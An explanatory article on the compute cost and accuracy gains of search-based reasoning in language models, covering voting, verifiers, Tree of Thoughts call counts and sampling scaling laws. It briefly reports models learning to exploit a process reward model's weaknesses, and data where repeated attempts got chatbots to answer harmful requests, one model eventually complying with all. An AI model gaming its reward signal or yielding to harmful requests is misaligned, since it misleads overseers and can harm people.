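# The Compute Cost of Search-Based Reasoning in Language Models, and What It Buys in Accuracy

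## What are search-based reasoning methods, and how is their cost counted?

Search-based reasoning is a family of techniques in which a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, uses extra computation while answering a question. The model may write out intermediate steps, try several solutions, or explore a tree of partial ones before it settles on an answer. Researchers call the computation that a finished model uses on a question inference-time compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as using more search, verification or tools during inference, typically with no lasting change to the model. Most of these methods therefore need only access to a model, but they repeat the extra computation for every question.

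### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: P(x₁…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁). Each new token takes another pass through the network, which also has to process the question, so the compute used grows with the number of tokens read and written.

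The procedure runs from left to right. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Thoughts* that such a model can fail when a problem requires looking ahead or when the outcome depends heavily on the first steps. The picks are also partly random, to a degree the user can set, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Several of the methods below depend on this variation.

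### Chains of thought and votes

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once said the cafeteria now has 27 apples. The correct answer is 23 − 20 + 6 = 9.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Wei and colleagues put a few examples with worked solutions before the question, and the model then wrote its own steps. In one case it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then used that 3 to compute 3 + 6 = 9. Writing out the steps makes the output longer. In an example from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), a direct answer took 15 output tokens and was wrong, while a correct chain of thought took 258.

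Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone improves accuracy by having models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character of the equation the problem needed. Accuracy was about the same as without the dots. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. In those models, at least, extra tokens improved accuracy only when they contained something the answer could build on.

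Self-consistency samples many chains instead of one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 independent chains for each question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. In the apples problem, five chains might end in 9, 9, 9, 3 (a chain that stops after lunch) and 49 (a chain that adds all three numbers), so the answer returned is 9. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct chains tend to agree on a final answer more than faulty ones do. It also needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice questions but is hard to apply to essays.

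Best-of-N replaces the vote with a verifier. The model samples N complete answers, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sampled 100 solutions per problem. If only one chain in five reaches the correct answer, 9, and three reach 49, the vote returns 49, but a good verifier can still pick the 9.

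The literature therefore distinguishes two success rates. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, and selected accuracy is the share for which the returned answer is correct. Adding samples can raise coverage and never lowers it, but whether it raises selected accuracy depends on how the method chooses which answer to return.

### Verifiers and process reward models

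A verifier is a program or model that judges whether all or part of an answer is good. Programs are more dependable where they apply. For example, a test suite can check code by running it, and a calculator can confirm that 3 + 6 = 9. But a calculator cannot confirm that a word problem about buying apples calls for addition, so people train models to make that kind of judgment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes checks that a program carries out from judgments that a model predicts, and warns that the predicted judgments are opaque and open to gaming.

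Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict whether a solution reaches the correct final answer. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by its final answer alone. Some labels are wrong because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the answer is 9, for example, the solution "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 × 3 = 9" is labelled correct even if the problem gives no reason to multiply by 3.

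A process reward model scores every step instead. To train one for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. A correct solution to the apple problem with steps at 0.98 and 0.95 scores 0.93. One that begins "23 + 20 = 43" might get 0.05 for that step and 0.90 for the sum after it, for a score of 0.045. The low first probability also shows where the solution went wrong.

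Accuracy depends considerably on the choice of verifier. Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of a set of recent exam questions in mathematics and science. Majority voting answered 61.3% of the questions correctly, the outcome-trained verifier 63.8% and the process reward model 72.9%. The two verifiers were trained on different data, which may explain part of the gap, but the process reward model also did better when the researchers trained smaller models of both kinds on identical solutions. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of training on grade-school problems, so the advantage may depend on the difficulty of the problems, the amount of labelling, or both.

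Step labels from people are expensive, and newer work tries to avoid them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the verifier receives a reward only for a correct final verdict, which should push it to learn to spot faulty steps. All learned verifiers still make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) collects evidence that models trained directly against a process reward model can learn to exploit its weaknesses, raising their scores without reasoning any better.

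Verifiers also add to the total compute. Lightman and colleagues' model scores every step of a solution in a single pass. By contrast, one type of verifier in *ScalePRM* (2025) writes out a rationale before each verdict, so checking a solution also requires generating reasoning tokens.

### Tree search and reasoning models

Tree search scores partial solutions, so the system can drop a bad start before spending compute on the rest of it, whereas voting and best-of-N compare only finished answers. In the apples problem, the model might propose three first steps: 23 − 20 = 3, 23 + 6 = 29 and 23 + 20 = 43. A verifier scores them, or the model does so itself when given a rating prompt. With a beam width of two, the search keeps two partial solutions at each step. Here it keeps the first two, and the model extends both to reach 9. Tree of Thoughts, from Yao and colleagues, is the best-known tree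 search method. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is more elaborate and grows the tree by repeatedly choosing between promising and little-explored branches.

A reasoning model does much of this inside one long text, because its developers train it, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained *DeepSeek-R1-Zero* without human-written reasoning. It rewarded the model by simple rules, for instance whether the answer matched or the code ran, and whether the output kept to the required format. The resulting text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for the full model, the company started with a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further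 training on selected outputs.

In the apples problem, a reasoning model might compute 9, then check it by redoing the sum as 23 + 6 − 20 before answering, without an outside program telling it to check. The model also decides when to stop, which makes its compute use hard to predict. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Users can influence the amount with an effort setting, which on some models ranges from "none" to "max".

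### Spending in sequence and in parallel

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2025) formally distinguishes two basic ways to use more compute on a question. In sequential scaling, each new state of the solution depends on the previous one, as in nₜ₊₁ = R(nₜ, p), where p is the problem and R is the model's next reasoning step. A longer chain of thought is the simplest example. In parallel scaling, the model produces several solutions independently, and an aggregation function, such as a vote or a verifier, turns them into one answer.

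Sequential tokens can build on earlier results and correct them, but they can also carry an early mistake forward. Parallel chains each start fresh, which protects against one bad opening, but no chain can use the others' results. Tree search combines the two approaches by expanding several partial solutions in parallel, then filtering them before the next round. A reasoning model generates tokens sequentially, though a user can run several copies of it in parallel.

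### Measures of cost

The simplest measure is the number of calls, meaning requests to the model. It is easy to know in advance, but it counts a call that returns one word the same as a call that returns ten pages. Counting tokens accounts for this difference. *BOSS* (2026), a method that works under a fixed token budget, counts both the prompt and output tokens of each call, and makes a call only if the most tokens it could use still fit in the budget.

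Money comes next. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the price of using a model as

c = a₁ × (input tokens) + a₂ × (output tokens)

where a₁ and a₂ are the provider's rates. When a user requests many samples from one prompt, the input counts once and every sample's output counts in full. The hidden reasoning of a reasoning model falls under output, even though the customer never sees it. OpenAI warns developers that a response can hit its length limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case they pay and get no visible answer.

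On OpenAI's *Pricing* page, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists $8 and $40 for that model. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for both models. This difference matters for older comparisons. Wang, Jain and colleagues recommended the total token count as the most holistic measure partly because many providers then charged the same for input and output tokens.

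Three other measures are floating-point operations (FLOPs), waiting time and energy. FLOPs count the arithmetic that the hardware performs. The arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of parameters the model uses, so a large model does much more of it than a small one to produce the same number of tokens. Waiting time is the delay the user notices. Energy use depends on the amount of arithmetic, the chips and how fully the operator loads them.

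The apple problem shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the prompt takes 100 tokens, a bare answer 5 and a chain of thought 50, all priced at GPT-6 Astra's rates. The verifier reads the question with each candidate and writes one token. The tree search has two rounds and a beam width of two, proposes three 15-token steps from each partial solution, and spends 10 tokens rating each proposal. The reasoning model writes 400 tokens. The last column counts the tokens that the system must write one after another, as a rough measure of waiting time.

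| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price | Tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 100 | 5 | $0.001 | 5 |
| Chain of thought | 1 | 100 | 50 | $0.004 | 50 |
| Self-consistency, 40 chains | 40 | 100 | 2,000 | $0.101 | 50 |
| Best-of-40 with verifier | 80 | 6,100 | 2,040 | $0.163 | 51 |
| Tree search | 12 | 1,455 | 225 | $0.026 | 110 |
| Reasoning model | 1 | 100 | 400 | $0.021 | 400 |

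Self-consistency costs nearly five times as much as the reasoning model but finishes much sooner if its 40 chains all run at once. At 100 tokens a second, the chains take half a second and the reasoning model takes four. Self-consistency would therefore suit someone waiting for an answer, while the reasoning model would suit someone paying for a million questions.

The ranking of tree search and the reasoning model also depends on the measure. Tree search uses fewer output tokens but more than three times as many total tokens, and the two cost nearly the same in dollars. Tree search has a large input because the model processes the question again for every proposal and every rating. Providers discount repeated text when they can reuse earlier processing. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate for GPT-6 Astra and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, so a large tree search can cost much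 less than its token count suggests.

Price also depends on speed. OpenAI's "Fast mode" doubles GPT-6 Astra's rates, and its "Batch" service, for work that can wait, halves them. The same 40 chains can cost 20 cents in Fast mode or 5 cents in Batch.

A fair comparison gives every method the same amount of one of these quantities, which researchers call a matched budget. The choice of quantity can change which method does best, as the tree and the reasoning model show. Prices per token are also misleading when models use different numbers of tokens. OpenAI makes this argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it says finishes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. The company has a commercial interest in the argument, but the arithmetic is sound. Claude Fable 5.2's rates are a fifth lower, so it would cost the same as Astra if it needed a quarter more tokens for the same task.

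## How does Tree of Thoughts work, and why is it expensive?

Yao and colleagues released Tree of Thoughts (ToT) in May 2023 and tested it mainly with GPT-4. A program outside the model runs the search. It keeps a list of partial solutions and repeatedly sends the model short requests, either to propose next steps or to judge how promising a partial solution looks. ToT is expensive because it can use hundreds of these requests on a puzzle that a single chain of thought would work through in a few dozen tokens.

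### Building the tree

To use the method on a new kind of problem, someone first has to decide what counts as one step, or "thought". Yao and colleagues used one equation for an arithmetic puzzle, one word for a crossword and a whole plan for a piece of writing. A thought should be short enough that the model can produce several good and different ones, but long enough to rate whether the solution is on track, which is impossible from a single token.

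A state consists of the question and the thoughts chosen so far. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) writes a state as s = [z₀, z₁, …, zₜ] and adds a new thought to the end of the list to get the next state, s′ = s + [zₜ₊₁]. If the model's vocabulary has |V| tokens and a thought is ℓ tokens long, then in principle about |V|^ℓ different thoughts could come next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a thought of ten tokens, that makes 10⁵⁰ possibilities, so the search relies on the model to suggest a handful worth considering.

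The program gets these suggestions in one of two ways. For long, open-ended thoughts such as paragraphs, it runs the same prompt several times and relies on randomness to make the results differ. Short thoughts would often come out identical that way, so the program sends one prompt asking for a list of different next steps. Sampling five thoughts takes five outputs, while listing eight takes only one.

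The program then has the model rate each new state. It can show the model one state at a time and ask for a value, either a number or a label such as "sure" or "impossible". When a state is hard to judge alone, as with the coherence of a passage, it can show several states together, ask which is best, and repeat the question to collect votes. Both kinds of rating are guesses about unfinished work, made by the same model that wrote it.

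Finally, the program needs a search order. Breadth-first search moves all the surviving states forward by one step, rates the results and keeps the best b, where b is the beam width. Depth-first search follows the most promising state until it reaches an answer or a state rated below a threshold, then goes back to the previous state and tries the next option there.

### The Game of 24, step by step

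In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each number once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues treated each equation as a thought, so a solution takes three steps.

At the first step, the program sends the four numbers and asks for possible equations. The model might reply with a list that includes

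- 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)
- 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6, 9, 13)
- 10 × 13 = 130 (left: 4, 9, 130)

The program then asks the model, separately for each set of leftover numbers, whether they can make 24. The model tries a few combinations, or judges that the numbers are too large or too small, and ends with "sure", "likely" or "impossible". No combination of 4, 9 and 130 makes 24, so the third state should be rated "impossible". A single rating may be wrong, so the program collects three. The method's public code, *tree of thought llm* (Yao, 2023), gives 20 points for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible". It adds the three scores together, so one "sure" outweighs three ratings of "likely".

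The program keeps only the five states with the highest totals. For each one, it prompts the model for possible second equations. For example, the state with 4, 4 and 10 left might lead to 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The program rates all the new states, again keeps five, and repeats the process once more. The third step can then produce 4 × 6 = 24, after which the model writes the three equations as one expression.

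The search helps because GPT-4 often went wrong in its first step. Yao and colleagues found that in about 60% of its chains of thought, the first equation already made 24 unreachable. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a related explanation: the model has to produce only single steps and rough ratings, which are much easier than a full solution, and an ordinary search algorithm puts them together.

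### Counting the calls

Suppose the model proposes k next steps from each state and the program collects m ratings for each proposal. Taking one state forward then costs one call for the proposals and km calls for the ratings. The program does this once for the starting numbers, then for b states at each of the remaining T − 1 steps, where T is the number of steps. The total is

calls = (1 + km)(1 + b(T − 1))

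The formula counts every output as a call and assumes that the first step yields at least b proposals. In the Game of 24, m = 3, b = 5 and T = 3, while k varies with the length of the model's list. If k = 8, for example, the search makes 25 × 11 = 275 calls.

| Step | States taken forward | Proposal calls | New states | Rating calls | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 | 25 |
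| 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 | 125 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 | 125 |
| All | 11 | 11 | 88 | 264 | 275 |

A chain of thought takes one call, while the search here takes 275, of which 264 rate steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gave an outside estimate of almost the same total, with about 70 states and 4 calls each. It concluded that the method would probably use more than 100 times the compute of one chain.

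Other counts look much lower. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) lists an average of 109.1 queries per puzzle. The difference probably lies in what counts as a query. OpenAI's interface can return several samples for one request, and Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) uses this feature in its version of the method. If the three ratings of a state arrive together, the search above needs 11 × 9 = 99 requests. In the final round, the model writes out an expression for each of the five surviving states and then rates it, which adds 10 more. The close match between this total of 109 and the published average may be partly chance, since k = 8 is a guess, but the calculation shows how 275 outputs can fit into about 100 requests.

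The beam limits how fast the number of calls grows. If the program kept every state, a search with k = 8 would end with 8³ = 512 final states and need 1,825 calls. The number of final states in the full tree grows as k to the power T, while the number of calls in the beam search grows linearly with T. Doubling the depth to six steps would raise the beam search's total to 650 calls, but the full tree would have 262,144 final states.

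The full tree for the Game of 24 is larger than k = 8 suggests. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there can be up to 36 first equations. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) computed the full trees, which average 3,698 states. They call breadth-first search especially impractical for ToT when nothing prunes the tree. An ordinary program without a language model can check that many states in a fraction of a second, so the puzzle is interesting only as a test of how well a model can search.

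### What the search achieved on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues collected 1,362 puzzles from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote out a chain of thought first. Self-consistency with 100 chains solved only 9.0%, because taking the most common answer helps little when nearly all the chains are wrong.

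ToT solved 45% with a beam width of one and 74% with a beam width of five. By the formula above, these searches take 75 and 275 calls if k = 8, so the first 75 calls brought most of the improvement and the next 200 added 29 points. The success rate fell to 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's proposals, to 31% when GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's proposals, and to 19% when GPT-3.5 did both.

For a stronger comparison, Yao and colleagues also sampled 100 answers per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any of them was right. They gave the following averages per puzzle:

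| Method | Solved | Output tokens | Input tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, beam width 5 | 74% | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 |

ToT wrote fewer tokens than the 100 chains and solved about 50% more puzzles, but it cost 57% more. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* calculates that the $0.74 spent on ToT would have bought about 150 chains. The main comparison, between ToT and 100 chains, therefore did not give both methods the same dollar budget.

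The printed price of ToT is also twice the price calculated from the token counts beside it. At the time, OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens for GPT-4, so 5,500 output tokens cost $0.33 and 1,400 input tokens cost $0.04, for a total of $0.37. The same arithmetic matches the prices in the other two rows to within a cent.

The input count of 1,400 is probably a misprint, and the $0.74 price is probably right. Sel and colleagues give the same 5,500 output tokens but 13,900 input tokens, which brings the price to $0.75. An input of 1,400 tokens spread over about 109 requests would also leave only 13 for each prompt, too few for the instructions and a worked example. At GPT-6 Astra's current rates, the corrected token counts would cost about $0.41.

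Samples requested together share one charge for the prompt, which lowers the price of the 100 chains. Sel and colleagues count the 421-token prompt once for every chain, which makes 42,100 input tokens. Yao and colleagues' figure of 2,200 is roughly what five requests for 20 chains each would use. If a provider charged for the prompt with every chain, the 100 chains would cost about $1.54 at 2023 prices, twice as much as the tree. The tree saves much less from shared charges because its prompts change during the search.

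### Scoring several answers at once

The 49% for the best of 100 chains is coverage, as defined in the previous section. Yao and colleagues judged the chains by the known answers, without needing a verifier to pick one. This is fine for this puzzle, because a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24, but it would overstate performance on a task without such a check.

ToT also ends with several outputs, up to five here. According to the code's official instructions, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the search returns these outputs as a list, and the short demonstration script prints only the first. The main script in Yao's code grades every output, then prints the average share of outputs that are right and the share of puzzles with at least one right output. The paper defines success for a single output but does not specify which of these two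 figures the 74% is.

ToT's lead of 74% over 49% holds under either way of scoring its five outputs. If a puzzle counted as solved when any of the five was right, ToT had five chances per puzzle and the sampled chains had 100. If the 74% is an average over the outputs, the comparison favored the sampled chains even more. The gap between 74% and 4% is less reliable because the 4% is the average for single chains, so ToT may have had five chances against one. Even so, five chains at 4% each would fall far short of 74%.

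The result also varies between runs. Yao and colleagues ran the original experiment in a notebook and later repeated it with the released code, which scored 69%, five points lower. They attributed the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output, and with only 100 puzzles, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Wang and colleagues, in their study of token budgets, later reached 72% at about 34 cents a puzzle by using GPT-3.5 for the ratings. The original paper reported 64% with the same split between models.

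### Writing tasks and ordinary questions

For the creative writing test, the model received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. The search has only one intermediate step, the plan, and keeps only one plan (a beam width of one). According to Hugging Face, the model writes five plans and votes five times on which is best, then writes five passages from the winning plan and votes five times again. That makes 20 outputs.

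Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the coherence of the passages from 1 to 10. Direct answers averaged 6.19, chains of thought 6.93 and ToT 7.56. GPT-4 also wrote the passages, so the comparison by human judges carries more weight. The judges, who were some of the paper's authors, compared 100 pairs without knowing which method had produced which passage. They preferred the ToT passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 about equally coherent.

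A ToT passage cost $0.32, about five times the $0.06 to $0.07 of the simpler methods. Most of the tokens are in the passages, and ToT generates five of them to return one. ToT improved quality modestly, but a cheaper method achieved a similar gain. When GPT-4 revised its direct answers over several rounds, their average score rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above ToT without revision.

*Tree of Thoughts* tested a similar two-stage search on 100 questions each from GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The model proposed five strategies, voted on them, wrote five solutions using the winning strategy, and voted on those.

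| Questions | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51% | 86% | 90% |
| StrategyQA | 73% | 82% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from the chain of thought, which takes one model call. The search added four correct answers on GSM8K and one on StrategyQA, and with 100 questions either gain could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues explain that GPT-4 was already good at these questions with a chain of thought, and that StrategyQA mostly tests knowledge, which a model can't gain by exploring more branches.

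### Crosswords, pruning and backtracking

The third main task was a set of 20 crosswords, each with a five-by-five grid and ten clues. A solution can take up to ten steps, so Yao and colleagues used depth-first search with a limit of 100 steps. At each state, the program turns the words already in the grid into letter constraints and prompts the model five times for words that might fit, with a confidence level for each. It tries the suggestion with the highest confidence first, then prompts the model to check whether each remaining clue still has a possible answer. If the model rates any clue impossible, for example because the answer would have to start with "tm", the program backtracks.

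The paper then tested the search with parts removed to see which ones mattered. It also tested a version that used the right answers to return the best grid the search had visited.

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| With the best grid it visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
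| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Without backtracking, the model gets barely more words right than with a chain of thought, so much of the advantage on this task comes from being able to undo a word. The best-grid version solved seven puzzles, compared with four for the ordinary search. In three cases, then, the ordinary search reached the complete solution but returned a different grid, because it returns the deepest grid it has reached, which can be wrong.

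Pruning helps overall but sometimes discards the right branch. The search without pruning found correct solutions to four puzzles but returned only one of them. The normal search could not solve three of those four within its 100 steps. GPT-4 did not recognise some rare or old words in the clues, so it rated correct grids as impossible.

*Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates* (Madahar, 2025) describes a general form of this weakness. It models an early rating as v = μ − λΔ + ε, where μ is the branch's true value, Δ is the number of steps before that value becomes apparent, λ is the strength of the bias against such delays, and ε is random error. Averaging repeated ratings reduces the random error but not the bias, so a good branch whose value appears late can still fall below the cutoff.

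The crosswords were also the most expensive task. Sel and colleagues count more than 200 queries, 96,700 input tokens and 21,800 output tokens per puzzle. At 2023 prices that is about $4.21 per puzzle, or $84 for all 20, which fits Yao and colleagues' estimate that the crossword experiments cost less than $100. Input accounts for more than two thirds of the cost because every request includes the grid and the clues again.

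Across all their tasks, Yao and colleagues estimated that ToT could need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a chain of thought, depending on the prompts and the search. Creative writing is near the bottom of that range, while the Game of 24 is near the top, with 5,500 tokens against about 67 for one chain. Yao and colleagues recommended ToT for problems that a chain of thought struggles with, and expected models to become cheap enough that the extra computation would not be an obstacle. They also suggested savings not included in the published version, such as stopping as soon as the search finds a solution, or keeping fewer states when the model rates some of them impossible. Sharing repeated text between branches would also reduce the input cost.

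## How much does accuracy rise with more samples?

In Yao and colleagues' Game of 24 test, at least one of 100 sampled chains of thought was correct for 49% of the puzzles, but a majority vote among them solved only 9%. Extra samples generally help much more with producing a right answer than with selecting it.

### Coverage on a single problem

Suppose each sample has a chance p of being correct, independently of the others. All N samples are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

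coverage after N samples = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.01, coverage reaches 50% at 69 samples and 95% at 299. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that for small p, the number of samples needed is about ln(1/δ)/p, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. That is roughly 0.7/p for 50% coverage and 3/p for 95%, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate takes about ten times as many samples.

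After N samples, the next one adds p(1 − p)^N to coverage. In the example, the first sample adds a full percentage point and the 300th adds 0.05 points, though both use the same compute. If p is zero, sampling never helps. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls these problems "blind spots" and points out that a finite run cannot count them, because some of the problems it misses may just have a very small p.

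### Coverage across a benchmark

Problems differ in difficulty, so using the average p in the formula overestimates coverage. In Zhao and Ren's example, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Two samples cover 50% of the problems, but the formula with p = 0.5 predicts 75%. In Wang and colleagues' study of token budgets, about 7.6% of GPT-4's chains on the Game of 24 were right. If every puzzle had that success rate, 100 chains would cover 99.96% of the puzzles, but they actually covered 56%.

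The main measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and formal proofs. It also made up to 250 attempts per bug on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects.

| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
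|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

The best system of the time fixed 43% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs in a single attempt. Coverage rose with more samples for almost every model and task. The exception was Pythia, a family of small open models, which solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that its training included too little code.

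In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The paper fits this growth with −log(coverage) ≈ a × N^(−b), where N is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. (It writes the exponent with the opposite sign.) For the largest Pythia model on MATH, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found a = 4.113 and b = 0.370, which give coverage of about 2% with one sample, 17% with 10, 47% with 100, 73% with 1,000 and 87% with 10,000.

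### Why the average follows a power law

This regularity is odd, because if each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all N samples fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential decline on individual problems, using Brown and colleagues' Pythia samples for 128 MATH problems. They saw it again in data on repeated attempts to make chatbots answer 159 harmful requests. The failure rate averaged over all the problems still fell much more slowly, as a power law.

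A single sample solves a given problem with some probability p. After N samples, a model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/N and almost certainly missed those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/N. If enough problems have a very small p, that share shrinks only slowly as N grows.

Suppose a model's chance p of solving a problem in one sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average failure rate after N samples is then the integral of (1 − p)^N over that range, which equals 1/(N + 1), so the model still misses 9% of the problems after ten samples. A model with p = 0.5 on every problem has the same average accuracy with one sample but misses only 0.1% after ten. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b−1), the average failure rate approaches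 C × Γ(b) × N^(−b) as N grows, where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is constant for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, and also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate implies a density of this form near p = 0.

Under a power law with exponent b, halving the failure rate requires multiplying the total number of samples by 2^(1/b), whereas under exponential decay it requires a fixed number of extra samples. The factor 2^(1/b) is about 6.5 for the largest Pythia model and about 36 for the smallest, which has b = 0.194.

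The failure rate does not always follow a power law. In the data on harmful requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct eventually complied with every request. With no near-impossible cases to slow the average decline, its failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws are so common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers find them interesting enough to publish.

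Theoretical work in 2026 has mostly built on this explanation. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law from the spread of problem difficulties. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a simplified linear model to study how training affects the hard problems, and finds two groups. The first group's share stays the same however much the model trains, while the second shrinks as the model's general error falls. The Pythia results fit this loosely, since b rises with every step up in model size, although a larger model is not the same as more training.

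### Forecasting from a few samples

Few people can afford 10,000 samples per problem, so researchers try to extrapolate the curve from a small number. The usual method fits a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticize this method. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly, the early samples show only the large term, but the small one determines the failure rate when there are many samples. They instead estimate the full distribution of p from the number of successes on each problem, and use more of their samples on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were closer than the usual method's to the results of the full 10,000 samples.

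Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, showed that any such forecast depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. A problem with p = 1/1,000 and one with p = 1/10,000 both score zero out of 16 more than 98% of the time. But with 1,000 samples, the model would solve the easier one 63% of the time and the harder one 10% of the time. Many different mixtures of hard problems produce the same scores at 16 samples, however many problems the benchmark has. Singh and Singh tested this on four sets of Brown and colleagues' results, using only 16 samples per problem. For each set, a range of failure rates at 1,000 samples fitted the data. The highest rate was 1.5 times the lowest in one set and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another.

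Forecast uncertainty varies a lot between benchmarks. With 64 samples per problem, the GSM8K forecast was almost exact. One problem had 13 correct samples out of 10,000 and all the others had success rates above 20%, so the hard problem was easy to identify from the scores.

### Majority voting

Suppose all the wrong samples give the same answer, so the vote is between two options. If the number of votes N is odd and each sample is right with probability p, the chance that the right answer wins is the binomial sum of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k) over every k greater than N/2.

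| Chance p per sample | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| Half the problems at 0.9, half at 0.45 | 68% | 70% | 68% | 58% |

Adding votes moves the accuracy of a majority vote towards 100% if p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above one half, and towards zero if p is below one half. The closer p is to one half, the more slowly accuracy changes.

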